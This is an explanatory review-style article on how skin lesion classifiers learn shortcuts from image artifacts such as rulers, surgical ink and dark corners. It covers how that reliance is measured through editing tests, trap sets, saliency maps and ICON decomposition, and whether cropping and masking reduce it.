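# Whether cropping, inpainting and debiasing stop skin lesion classifiers from relying on image artifacts

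## Skin lesion classifiers and the artifacts they can learn from

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mark on the skin and outputs a diagnosis, or a score for how likely the mark is to be cancer. Most work in the field concerns melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells. Surgeons can cure melanoma with a simple excision if it is caught early, but it causes about 75% of deaths from skin tumours (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024, *BCN20000*). The classifier has to tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes, mainly nevi (ordinary moles) and benign keratoses.

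Skin lesion classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks, which build up a description of an image from small local patterns. Developers take a network already trained to sort everyday photographs and train it further on thousands of lesion images with known diagnoses. In ordinary training, nothing marks which part of the picture holds the medical evidence. The network learns to use whatever pixels predict the label, and some of those pixels may show a ruler, a pen mark, a sticker or the dark rim of a lens. These are artifacts, a term for anything in the image that is not skin or lesion biology, or that comes from taking the picture. Hair counts as an artifact by convention. An artifact becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but carries no dependable diagnostic information elsewhere.

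Researchers have tried to stop classifiers from using these shortcuts by cropping images, painting artifacts out, and changing how the network trains. These methods work to the extent that they make the model rely less on the artifact, meaning that its output changes less when someone adds the artifact, removes it or makes it uninformative.

### Images, scores and error rates

Dermatologists use two kinds of image. Dermoscopic images are taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light source. Polarised light, or a layer of gel or fluid on the skin, reduces surface reflection and makes deeper structures visible. Clinical images are ordinary photographs taken with a camera or phone. The same lesion can look very different in the two, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, cite earlier evidence that this difference affects model performance. They add that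 clinics use different brands and models of instrument, and that networks can easily distinguish camera models.

For a yes-or-no task, the network outputs a number, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it correctly leaves unflagged. On a test set of 20 malignant and 80 benign lesions, a classifier that flags 16 of the malignant lesions and 24 of the benign ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 75%. Plain accuracy is misleading on such a set because a program that called every lesion benign would score 80% while missing every cancer. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

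AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it can hide the effect of an artifact. If every lesion in a test set had ink, and the ink raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. However, more benign lesions would cross the threshold for a malignant classification, so specificity would fall.

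Neither measure gives the chance that a flagged lesion is a melanoma, which also depends on how common melanoma is. According to the meta-analysis *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, melanomas make up 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess but 30–50% of most test sets. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, three in four flags are correct when 40% of lesions are melanomas, but only about one in eight is correct when 3% are. False alarms from pen marks would therefore make up a larger share of flags in a clinic than in most published test sets.

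### Seven artifacts

Most of the public images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps an open archive of dermoscopic images and has run yearly classification contests. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, went through 2,594 ISIC images by hand, along with 872 from a teaching atlas, and recorded seven kinds of artifact. Much later work uses the same list:

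- Hair: strands that lie across the lesion and hide parts of it.
- Dark corners, or vignetting: underlit edges where the round lens of the dermatoscope does not fill the rectangular picture.
- Gel border: a bright ring at the edge of the contact gel.
- Gel bubbles: small, bright, round bubbles trapped in the gel.
- Rulers: the straight edges or tick marks of a scale beside the lesion.
- Ink: blue, black or violet traces of a surgical pen.
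- Coloured patches: adhesive discs or stickers on the skin near the lesion.

Artifacts are common in skin lesion images. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, labelled 19,000 images from the ISIC 2019 contest and found hair in 56.8% of them, gel bubbles in 37.2%, dark corners in 32.7% and rulers in 20.3%. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, checked all 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images and found dark corners in 9,187 (about 36%), rulers in 3,445 (about 14%) and ink in 621 (about 2%). The ruler figures may differ because of definitions and image selection. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues count a single tick mark at the edge of the picture as a ruler. In the cases that went to manual review, their two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on patches, rulers and dark corners but noticeably less on gel borders and gel bubbles,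 so the figures for gel artifacts are less reliable.

### Why artifacts go together with diagnoses

Image artifacts can correlate with malignancy partly because of ordinary clinical practice. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are associated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. Ink is too, because dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy. Even general-purpose AI systems that handle both text and images have learned this association. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports two internal features, nominally for purpura (bleeding under the skin) and tattoos, that responded to blue or purple pen marks. When the researchers drew such marks on generated pictures of plain skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose.

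The other part is that clinics differ in both equipment and patients. The shape of the dark ring around a picture varies with the device, so Attia and Mukherjee argue that it acts as a hidden label for the clinic. That label is informative about diagnosis because clinics see very different mixes of cases. HAM10000 combines images from a Vienna referral centre, whose high-risk patients often have many moles, with images from a primary care practice in Queensland, whose patients typically have severe sun damage (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). The two sites used different devices. ISIC 2019 adds images from a Barcelona hospital that receives difficult cases from across its region, and about 20% of the Barcelona pictures have a dark frame.

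Melanomas make up 23% of the Barcelona training images and 11% of the HAM10000 training split that Attia and Mukherjee used. A network that recognized the Barcelona images by any visual trace could therefore roughly double its estimate of the chance of melanoma without using the lesion itself.

Hair is harder to account for, but it might simply reflect age, sex and body site. In the Barcelona training data, the average age is 43 for nevi and 60 for melanomas, and melanomas appear on the head and neck about twice as often as nevi do. In the ISIC archive, coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions but, in the sets researchers have studied, beside no malignant ones.

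### Weak correlations and large effects

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, measured how strongly each artifact goes with malignancy in ISIC 2019. They compared melanomas with benign lesions, left out the carcinomas, and used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Their procedure has a "bias factor" that sets how far they exaggerate the correlations. At factor 0, an ordinary random split, the training images gave these values:

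| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy |
|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.142 |
| Dark corner | 0.119 |
| Ink | 0.023 |
| Hair | −0.104 |
| Coloured patch | −0.138 |

All of these correlations are low. The largest is for rulers, and squaring it shows that they account for about 2% of the variance in diagnosis. Classifiers rather than people labelled the artifacts, and random labelling errors tend to pull correlations toward zero, so the true values may be somewhat higher, though probably not by much.

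The effects on models can be much larger than such figures suggest. Networks still diagnose well above chance when trained on images with the lesion covered. *S²COPE* (2026) pasted a coloured patch into malignant images that a classifier built on a vision-language model had got right, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. Filtering patch images out of the training data and retraining the final layer reduced that only to 59.9%.

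Bissoto and colleagues offered two explanations in 2020, after finding similarly modest correlations in their hand-labelled images. One is that the network combines many weak cues. By a rough calculation, if the seven artifacts occurred independently, their best linear combination would correlate with malignancy at about 0.26 in ISIC 2019. That is nearly twice the correlation for rulers alone, but still modest. The other explanation, which they thought more probable, is that the network mainly uses cues they had not annotated. A slight difference in equipment or procedure may be invisible to a person and easy for a network to exploit. Both explanations can be true, and the 2022 experiments on images from other sources left Bissoto and colleagues with much the same suspicion about unannotated cues.

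The correlation coefficient may also explain part of the puzzle, because it understates how predictive a rare cue can be. If a fifth of all lesions are malignant and 7% of images contain a patch, all of them benign, then a network that learns "patch means benign" has a rule that never fails in training. Yet the correlation between patches and malignancy is only −0.137, almost exactly the measured value.

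Ink does not fit this account so well. It appears in only about 2% of the ISIC 2019 images, but if every one of those showed a melanoma, the same calculation would give about 0.3. The measured value is 0.023, so ink is only weakly associated with the diagnosis in ISIC 2019. Even so, Bissoto and colleagues cite an analysis of the ISIC 2019 contest in which ink was particularly harmful to the top-ranked models' recognition of melanoma. An artifact can spoil a prediction without having served as a shortcut in training, and ink may do so partly because it resembles features of the lesion. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list the blue-white veil, a hazy blue area that dermatologists treat as a warning sign of melanoma, among the structures that annotators most often confuse with ink.

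Networks can learn to detect these artifacts. When Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network for each artifact, the AUC reached 0.98 for rulers, ink and patches, and for patches it stayed that high with 90% of the image covered. But a network that can detect an artifact does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed in *ICON decomposition* that common auditing methods fail to distinguish detection from use, and flag artifacts that were absent from a model's training data.

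### The image sets

Eight image collections recur in experiments on the remedies. Besides ISIC and HAM10000, they include PH2, a small Portuguese set, and the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection also known as Derm7pt. For *PAD-UFES-20*, Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020) collected smartphone pictures in Brazil and discarded those in which hair or ink completely hid the lesion. According to *PRISM*, the set has since grown into PAD-UFES-20+, with 16,318 samples. MClass is a benchmark that well over a hundred dermatologists have also taken. The Asan set has patients from a broader range of ethnic groups than the ISIC data, which are mostly from white patients.

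The Heidelberg set has two images of each lesion, one with surgical ink and one without. It comes from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019), which tested a network with European approval as a medical device.

| Image set | Size | Image type | Known artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 25,331 (2019 training set) | Dermoscopic | All seven |
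| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Dermoscopic | Hair, rulers; curators removed images with obstructing gel bubbles |
| PH2 | 200 (40 melanomas) | Dermoscopic | Dark corners (92.0%), hair (37.5%), gel bubbles (34.0%); no rulers or patches |
| Interactive Atlas (Derm7pt) | 1,011 lesions | One dermoscopic and one clinical image per lesion | Gel bubbles (76.2%) and hair (64.8%) in the dermoscopic images; few dark corners; rulers of a different style from ISIC's |
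| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 (52 melanomas) | Clinical | Ink, hair |
| MClass | 100 dermoscopic and 100 clinical (20 malignant in each) | Both | No artifact labels |
| Asan test set | 852 | Clinical | No artifact labels |
| Heidelberg paired set | 130 lesions (23 malignant), two images each | Dermoscopic | Ink in one image of each pair |

Some of these sets overlap. ISIC 2019 contains HAM10000, and the dermoscopic half of MClass comes from the ISIC archive, so neither is an independent test for a model trained on ISIC. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had to remove the shared MClass images from their training data. Several sets also contain very few melanomas. Detecting one more or one fewer changes sensitivity by 5 percentage points on either half of MClass and by 2.5 points on PH2, which is as large as many reported improvements.

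### Three questions for every remedy

1. Does the model still respond to the artifact?
2. Does it now use another cue instead?
3. Does it diagnose better on images from elsewhere?

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A classifier that no longer reacts to rulers may give more weight to dark corners, which are associated with the same diagnosis in ISIC 2019, and so shift its reliance to another artifact without reducing it. It may also ignore every artifact on the list and still do badly in a new clinic, where the camera, patients and artifacts are different.

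Scores on an ordinary test split are a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on artifacts. In the random split of ISIC 2019, the correlation between rulers and malignancy is 0.142 in the training images and 0.162 in the test images, so relying on rulers also improves a model's test score. A remedy that reduces this reliance may therefore lower the score. To expose the reliance, researchers build trap sets, in which artifacts correlate with the diagnosis in opposite directions in training and testing.

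## How reliance on an artifact is measured, and how it can move

### What a same-source score rewards

Most studies score a classifier on a same-source test set, meaning images held out at random from the same collection as the training images. If a model stops relying on a shortcut, its score on this set falls by the amount the shortcut had added.

In August 2026, Rane and colleagues measured how much an artifact raised a classifier's accuracy. They pasted a microscope-lens artifact into a share of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, trained a network on the result, and compared its balanced accuracy on the same test images with and without the artifact. The network scored 7.0 percentage points higher with the artifact when 90% of the training melanomas had carried it, and about 1.3 points higher when 40% had.

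Bissoto and colleagues reported a drop in score of this kind in 2022. Their training method made networks more robust to artifacts, but it scored below ordinary training when the artifacts were only weakly tied to the diagnosis. They warned that such harm can be illusory. But a lower score doesn't show that a remedy worked, because a remedy that merely damages the network also lowers the score.

One improvement is to score images with and without the artifact separately. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) cites similar figures from the ISIC 2019 contest, where average sensitivity was 0.70 for melanomas overall but 0.53 for melanomas with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks were more common beside actinic keratoses (scaly precancerous spots) and basal cell carcinomas, so a classifier choosing among many diagnoses could mistake an inked melanoma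 for one of these. That may explain why sensitivity was so much lower for inked melanomas even though Bissoto and colleagues had found a negligible correlation between ink and malignancy, which they calculated without the carcinomas. But the inked melanomas may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons, so the comparison can't show that ink caused the difference.

### Changing only the artifact

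The cleanest way to separate an artifact's effect on a classifier from the lesion's is to photograph the same lesion twice, once with the artifact and once without. If the camera, lighting and framing stay the same, any change in the classifier's output comes from the artifact. Winkler and colleagues did this with surgical ink for the Heidelberg set, and the ink reduced their network's specificity by almost half.

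Such pairs are rare. Collecting them requires physicians and machine learning researchers to work together, which *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes as expensive and labour-intensive. A pair also can't show why the output changed. The network may have learned in training to associate ink with cancer, or it may be treating the ink as part of the lesion.

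Most researchers edit existing photographs instead. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested a network's reliance on coloured patches in both directions. They removed patches from benign images by inpainting, which fills a masked area with plausible skin, and they pasted patches into malignant images. They summarised the effect as a mean absolute deviation:

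MAD = (1/n) × Σ |p(edited image) − p(original image)|

Here n is the number of images and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. Suppose the probabilities for four benign lesions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 with a patch, and 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.70 without it. The absolute changes are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and their mean, the MAD, is 0.10.

The formula doesn't show whether a probability rose or fell. In the example, the probability of a benign diagnosis fell for three lesions and rose for one. Nauta and colleagues therefore also reported the share of images whose probability of the correct diagnosis fell, and the share of decisions that flipped. Their network classified a lesion as malignant when its probability of malignancy reached 0.4. In the example, only the third lesion crossed that threshold, so one decision in four flipped.

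Both numbers are useful because a large shift in probability can change fewer decisions than a tiny one if the probabilities start farther from the threshold. Removing a patch from a benign image tests whether the correct answer depended on it. Pasting a patch beside a melanoma tests whether it can make the network miss the cancer. Pasted patches usually had this effect in the original network.

An edit can change a classifier's predictions even when it removes no artifact. To check for this, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of images that had no patch, and the network's sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870. Many of the largest drops came from images in which the inpainting covered part of the lesion. For the insertion test, they discarded images in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They also inpainted the area each patch had covered. This hardly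 changed the predictions, so the effect of inserting a patch came from the patch itself and not from the loss of the skin beneath it.

Inserting an artifact into an image is also a harder test to interpret when a remedy has removed that artifact from the training images. The model's output may change because the training images contained no such object, even if the model has learned no link between the object and a diagnosis. The change is still dangerous in a clinic, but it needs a different fix.

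Image generators can make more elaborate edits, but with these it is harder to change one feature without changing others. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used a generator with separate controls for seven clinical features of a lesion. Turning up pigmentation raised a separate evaluator's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its score for blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds to the pigmentation control could therefore be responding mostly to the veil.

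Rahman and colleagues also tested the audit itself, which few studies do. They trained 16 classifiers to recognise a single known feature, using training images matched on the other six, and the audit identified the right feature every time. They then ran it on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. These also produced statistically significant responses, though smaller ones relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores. A significant change after an edit is therefore weak evidence without such a baseline. The features were clinical signs, not artifacts, but the same problem would arise with an edit that added a ruler and slightly changed the skin.

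When a remedy trains the classifier on edited images, the choice of editing tool matters too. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used one generator for training and another for the audit. If the same generator were used for both, a classifier could look robust only because it had learned to match its predictions to that generator's edits.

An artifact must also be present for the reliance to show. In their 2023 work on small shifts, Bissoto and colleagues put a coloured square at the edge of every HAM10000 training image and varied how often its colour agreed with the diagnosis, from 52% to 80%. They then tested the networks under four conditions:

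- squares with the same colours and the same link to the diagnosis;
- squares with the same colours and a different link;
- no squares;
- squares in new colours.

As the link in training grew stronger, scores rose in the first condition and fell in the second, and the effect was visible even at the weakest links. When there were no squares, or the squares had new colours, scores barely changed. The networks had learned useful features of the lesion, but they used the square whenever a familiar one was present. A classifier can therefore do well at a clinic that has no rulers, or rulers of another style, and still rely on the rulers it saw in training.

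### Trap sets

Trap sets test for reliance on real artifacts without editing any pixels. Bissoto and colleagues built the first ones for skin lesions in 2020. An optimisation program splits the labelled images into training and test sets so that the way artifacts correlate with diagnoses differs as much as possible between the two. For example, it might put most of the malignant lesions with dark corners in the training set and most of the benign lesions with dark corners in the test set. A network that learns to treat dark corners as a sign of malignancy then gets those test images wrong.

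The 2022 version added the bias factor, which Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, explain as a probability. For each image, it is the chance that the image goes where the program assigned it and not to a random part. At factor 1 the split follows the program throughout. The correlations with malignancy in ISIC 2019 at factor 1 were as follows:

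| Artifact | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corner | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Ruler | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Hair | −0.282 | 0.296 |
| Gel border | 0.178 | −0.350 |
| Ink | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubble | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Coloured patch | −0.062 | −0.319 |

An ordinary network trained and tested on this split reached an AUC of only 0.58. In the 2020 experiments, a smaller network scored 0.447, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that it relied on cues whose link to the diagnosis was reversed in the test set.

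The last two rows of the table show a gap in the method, because gel bubbles and coloured patches keep the same sign in training and in the trap test. No split can reverse the sign for patches, which appear only beside benign lesions. The rule "patch means benign" is more useful on the trap test than in training, so a remedy could leave reliance on patches untouched without lowering its test score. The test is much stronger for rulers, dark corners and hair.

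Factor 1 is also a harsher test than any clinic is likely to present. Intermediate factors are more realistic but less revealing. At 0.5, the correlation for rulers is 0.246 in training and only −0.074 in the test, so a network loses little by using rulers. Each factor produces a different split, so some of the change in score between factors may come from the change of images.

### Saliency maps

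A saliency map colours an image according to how much each area is supposed to have influenced the output. The developer has a reason for concern if the colour is on a ruler, and may still have one if it is on the lesion.

Saliency maps are not reliable enough to measure reliance on an artifact. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried two common mapping methods on their networks and abandoned both, one because it failed on a complex architecture and the other because its maps were too coarse. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier findings that some maps stay the same when the model's weights are randomised, and that common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a shortcut that researchers had planted. Even an accurate map mainly shows location, so it can't easily distinguish reliance on the lesion from reliance on a colour tint that covers the whole picture.

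Training a model to produce better maps can improve the maps without making the model much less reliant on the artifact. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this on artificial pictures of clothing, where they could plant a coloured square, a telltale background or a tint as a shortcut to the label. Some of their training methods rewarded maps that concentrated on the clothing. These methods raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Methods that changed the training images, chiefly by showing the network the clothing alone, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

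Dembinsky and colleagues checked what the networks used by showing them the clothing and the shortcut separately. A network that still does well on the shortcut alone still uses it, whatever its map looks like. Skin images rarely allow such a clean separation, and the study involved no medical images, but the result is a good reason to check an improved map with an editing test or a trap set.

### Detectable and used

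Another approach is to look for the artifact inside the model. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained dedicated artifact detectors, which still found rulers with an AUC of 0.88 when 90% of each image was covered. This shows that the covered images still contained information about rulers, but it doesn't show whether a diagnostic network uses that information.

To examine a diagnostic network, auditors often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal features whether an image contains a ruler. If the probe succeeds, the ruler's presence can be predicted from those features, but the network may not use the ruler in its diagnosis. Early layers record edges and colours of all kinds, and later layers may discard them. A probe can succeed even when the features contain nothing about rulers themselves. If a network recognises melanomas purely from the lesion, and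 melanomas often have rulers beside them, its "looks like melanoma" feature will predict rulers better than chance.

Concept activation vectors have a similar weakness. These are directions in the feature space that lead from images without an artifact to images with it, and the auditor measures how the output changes along that direction. If rulers are more common in the audited images of melanoma, the direction leads partly toward melanoma as well. The method can also miss features that a model uses. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, it identified the right feature in only 11 of the 16 classifiers.

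ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, audits many concepts at once, including the diagnosis. It starts with images labelled for every concept and with the network's features for those images at one layer. Partial least squares then finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of features that vary together most strongly. ICON subtracts that pair and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

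It then divides credit for the variation in each pair's feature mix among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight goes first and is credited with all the variation it can explain. Each later concept, in order of weight, is credited only with the additional variation it explains. Summing over the pairs gives a share for each concept, a share for the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder, which together make up 100% of the variation at that layer. A ruler that merely accompanies melanoma should get almost no share, because the diagnosis already explains that variation.

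Rane and colleagues used the planted microscope lens as a test with a known answer, training ten networks with the artifact in 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, the microscope's share of importance at the output, among the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses in the audit, rose from about 0% to 43%. The microscope was detectable in the early layers even of the network that had never trained on it, but it faded before the output, whereas it persisted to the output in a network trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas.

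Rane and colleagues then looked for false alarms. They audited the clean network on image sets in which the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the microscope less than 1% in the last two layers for every set, while the probe's figure reached 12%. They also stamped a time and date on some of the microscope images and audited the network trained with the microscope in 40% of melanomas. No network had been trained on timestamps. ICON's figure again stayed below 1%, but one kind of concept activation vector gave the timestamp about 9%, and another gave it anywhere from 0.5% to 11%.

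This is good evidence that ICON avoids a common kind of false alarm, but ICON has limits as a test of a remedy. It detects only linear relationships and only labelled concepts. Its rule for dividing credit is also a convention. If a network uses two closely correlated artifacts, ICON credits whatever they share to the stronger one, so the weaker one may look less important than it is. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

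### How removing one shortcut strengthens another

An invented example shows how a classifier's reliance can shift from rulers to dark corners even when a remedy works as intended.

Suppose that half of all lesions are malignant and a classifier has three yes-or-no cues. The lesion's appearance matches the diagnosis in 65% of images. The presence of a ruler matches it in 70%, because clinicians tend to measure suspicious lesions. The presence of a dark corner matches the presence of a ruler in 90% of images, perhaps because one clinic uses both a certain lens and a certain ruler. The dark corner has no other connection with the diagnosis. Given the diagnosis, the lesion cue is independent of the other two.

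The best classifier adds up the evidence from each cue, counting it as positive for malignant and negative for benign. The weight of a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

- Lesion: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.619
- Ruler: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847
- Dark corner: 0, because it adds nothing once the ruler is known

When the lesion and the ruler disagree, the ruler outweighs the lesion by 0.847 to 0.619. The classifier therefore follows the ruler in every decision, and its accuracy at the home clinic is 70%.

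If a remedy then removes every ruler perfectly and the developers retrain the classifier, the dark corner is no longer redundant. It agrees with the diagnosis when it matches a correct ruler or differs from a wrong one, which happens in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of images. Its weight rises from 0 to ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.663, which is just enough to override the lesion, so every decision now follows the corner.

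| Cues left in the training images | Decisions follow | Accuracy at home | Accuracy where neither artifact is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, ruler, dark corner | Ruler | 70% | 50% |
| Lesion, dark corner | Dark corner | 66% | 50% |
| Lesion | Lesion | 65% | 65% |

The remedy has lowered accuracy by four points at the home clinic and has not raised it at the other clinic. The classifier that uses only the lesion scores one point lower at the home clinic but 15 points higher at the other, so choosing by accuracy at the home clinic would select the wrong model. The two classifiers that rely on artifacts would look slightly better by AUC, because their scores still include the lesion's contribution. At the other clinic they would reach 0.575, compared with 0.65 for the lesion alone.

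The outcome depends on how closely the artifacts are correlated. If the corner matched the ruler in 85% of images instead of 90%, it would agree with the diagnosis only 64% of the time. The lesion would then outweigh the corner, and deleting the ruler would raise accuracy at the other clinic from 50% to 65%. The outcome changes when the match rate crosses 87.5%. Real networks use many more cues, and graded ones, so their reliance would probably shift gradually. There is evidence of such shifts outside dermatology. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of research on language models, reports a finding by Li and colleagues that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others.

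A test aimed only at rulers would miss the shift in this example. Adding a ruler would give a MAD of zero and flip no decisions, but adding or removing a dark corner would flip every decision. A trap set would also expose the problem, because it reverses the correlation of both rulers and dark corners with the diagnosis. It could miss the shift if reliance had moved to coloured patches, whose correlation a trap set can't reverse, or to some unlabelled trace of the camera. Images from a clinic where that cue no longer predicts the diagnosis might still reveal it, if the test includes enough melanomas to distinguish a real drop in performance from chance.

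## Cropping and masking the image

Rulers, coloured patches and dark corners usually lie outside the lesion, so the most direct remedy is to remove everything outside it. The developer does not need to label artifacts or know which ones a network uses. The method requires only a rectangle or an outline around each lesion, drawn by a person or by a segmentation model, a program that marks the pixels belonging to the lesion.

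### Three ways to remove the background

Cropping cuts the picture down to a rectangle around the lesion. Classifiers take images of a fixed size, usually a few hundred pixels on a side, so the lesion then fills more of the input. Masking keeps the whole frame but turns every pixel outside the lesion's outline black. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried averaging, which uses a less abrupt background than black. They computed the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images and copied it into the area outside the lesion's outline in every training and test image.

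| Method | Artifacts on the lesion | Skin and artifacts beside the lesion | Lesion size and position | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping to a rectangle | Remain | Remain inside the rectangle | Mostly gone after a tight crop | No artificial edge |
| Masking in black | Remain | Gone | Remain | Sharp artificial edge |
| Averaged background | Remain | Gone | Remain | Softer artificial edge |

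None of these methods removes artifacts that lie across the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues point out that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often do, and Wegley and colleagues describe ink marks on the lesion. A colour cast from the camera or its light also remains, because it covers the lesion.

A lesion's size and position in the image are less obvious cues that can remain after cropping or masking. Dermatologists consider a lesion's size, but photographers use no standard magnification, so size in the image is a poor guide to size on the skin. When Bissoto and colleagues put a black box over every lesion in training and testing, networks reached an AUC of 0.771 on ISIC images, compared with 0.863 on untouched images. With an averaged background around the box, which left little visible except the box's size and position, the networks still reached 0.670.

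A network can even use a lesion's position as a proxy for an artifact. After the averaged background hid the coloured patches in some images, one of the networks still grouped those images together, apparently because their lesions sat toward the left of the frame. A tight crop mostly removes position and size as cues, since every lesion then fills the picture. Some information about size probably remains, because enlarging a small lesion blurs it.

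Developers usually treat training and test images alike, though a method called NoiseCrop masks only at test time.

### Cropping out surgical ink

The best-known cropping result comes from the Heidelberg set, which pairs an inked and an ink-free picture of each of 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas. Winkler and colleagues also cropped the ink out of the inked pictures by hand and ran the same commercial network, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, on all three versions.

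| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 nevi | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Inked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Inked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Cropping removed the harm from the ink and also improved specificity beyond its level on the unmarked images. Removing the ink alone should have returned specificity to about 84%, but it rose to 97.2%, and the 95% confidence intervals for the unmarked images (76.0% to 89.8%) and the cropped ones (92.1% to 99.0%) don't overlap. The AUC was also higher than on the unmarked images, so cropping did more than lower every score by the same amount.

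One possible explanation is scale, since a cropped lesion fills more of the network's input and its fine structures remain visible when the software shrinks the picture to the required size. Another is framing, since cropping centers the lesion and removes whatever else was near the edges of the unmarked pictures, perhaps including dark corners or hair that had raised some of the scores. The cropped pictures may also have looked more like the network's training images.

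Cropped versions of the unmarked photographs would have helped separate these effects from the removal of the ink, but Winkler and colleagues had only the three sets. The 97.2% figure is therefore good evidence that this network did better on cropped pictures, but weaker evidence of how much cropping offsets its reliance on ink. Cropping didn't change the network itself, so the network would presumably still react to ink in uncropped pictures. Winkler and colleagues advised clinicians to keep ink out of pictures meant for a classifier.

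In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect evidence that scale matters. They trained two kinds of network on ISIC images, then blurred the test images by increasing amounts. The kind that was better at telling melanomas from other lesions had an AUC of 0.92 without blur, 0.85 with moderate blur and 0.62 with the heaviest blur. Networks evidently use fine detail, and a lesion that takes up a small part of the frame loses detail when the image is shrunk.

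Petrie and colleagues had cropped all their images by hand, partly for that reason. They had also noticed in early experiments that their networks were using the large coloured disks beside several thousand nevi as cues. Their rule was to keep the crop roughly square, leave a margin no wider than the lesion's diameter, and cut out disks, rulers and ink where possible. With the widest margin allowed, a round lesion fills only about 9% of the picture, which leaves plenty of room for an artifact close to the lesion.

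The study reported no scores for uncropped images, so it doesn't show how the disks had affected performance or whether the networks shifted to another cue. Still, experienced researchers considered the problem serious enough to crop a large archive by hand.

### Separating scale from background

Retraining the same network on several versions of the same images makes it possible to vary scale and background separately. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, did this with the ISIC 2017 images, using 2,150 for training and 600, including 117 melanomas, for testing. They trained with outlines that experts had drawn by hand. They then tested each network twice, once with hand-drawn outlines and once with outlines from a segmentation model. The AUCs for melanoma were as follows:

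| Version of the images | Hand-drawn outlines | Automatic outlines at test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.872 | (no outline) |
| Black background, original scale | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Black background, cropped to the lesion | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Cropped to the lesion, background kept | 0.864 | 0.871 |
| Cropped with a margin, background kept | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Whole image plus the outline as an extra input | 0.872 | 0.812 |

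Blacking out the background at the original scale lowered the AUC by 0.047. Enlarging the same blacked-out lesions to fill the frame raised it by 0.050, to about its original level. Scale therefore matters about as much as the entire background, at least for this network. The best version was a rectangle 1.4 times as wide and as high as the lesion, which enlarges the lesion but keeps some of the surrounding skin.

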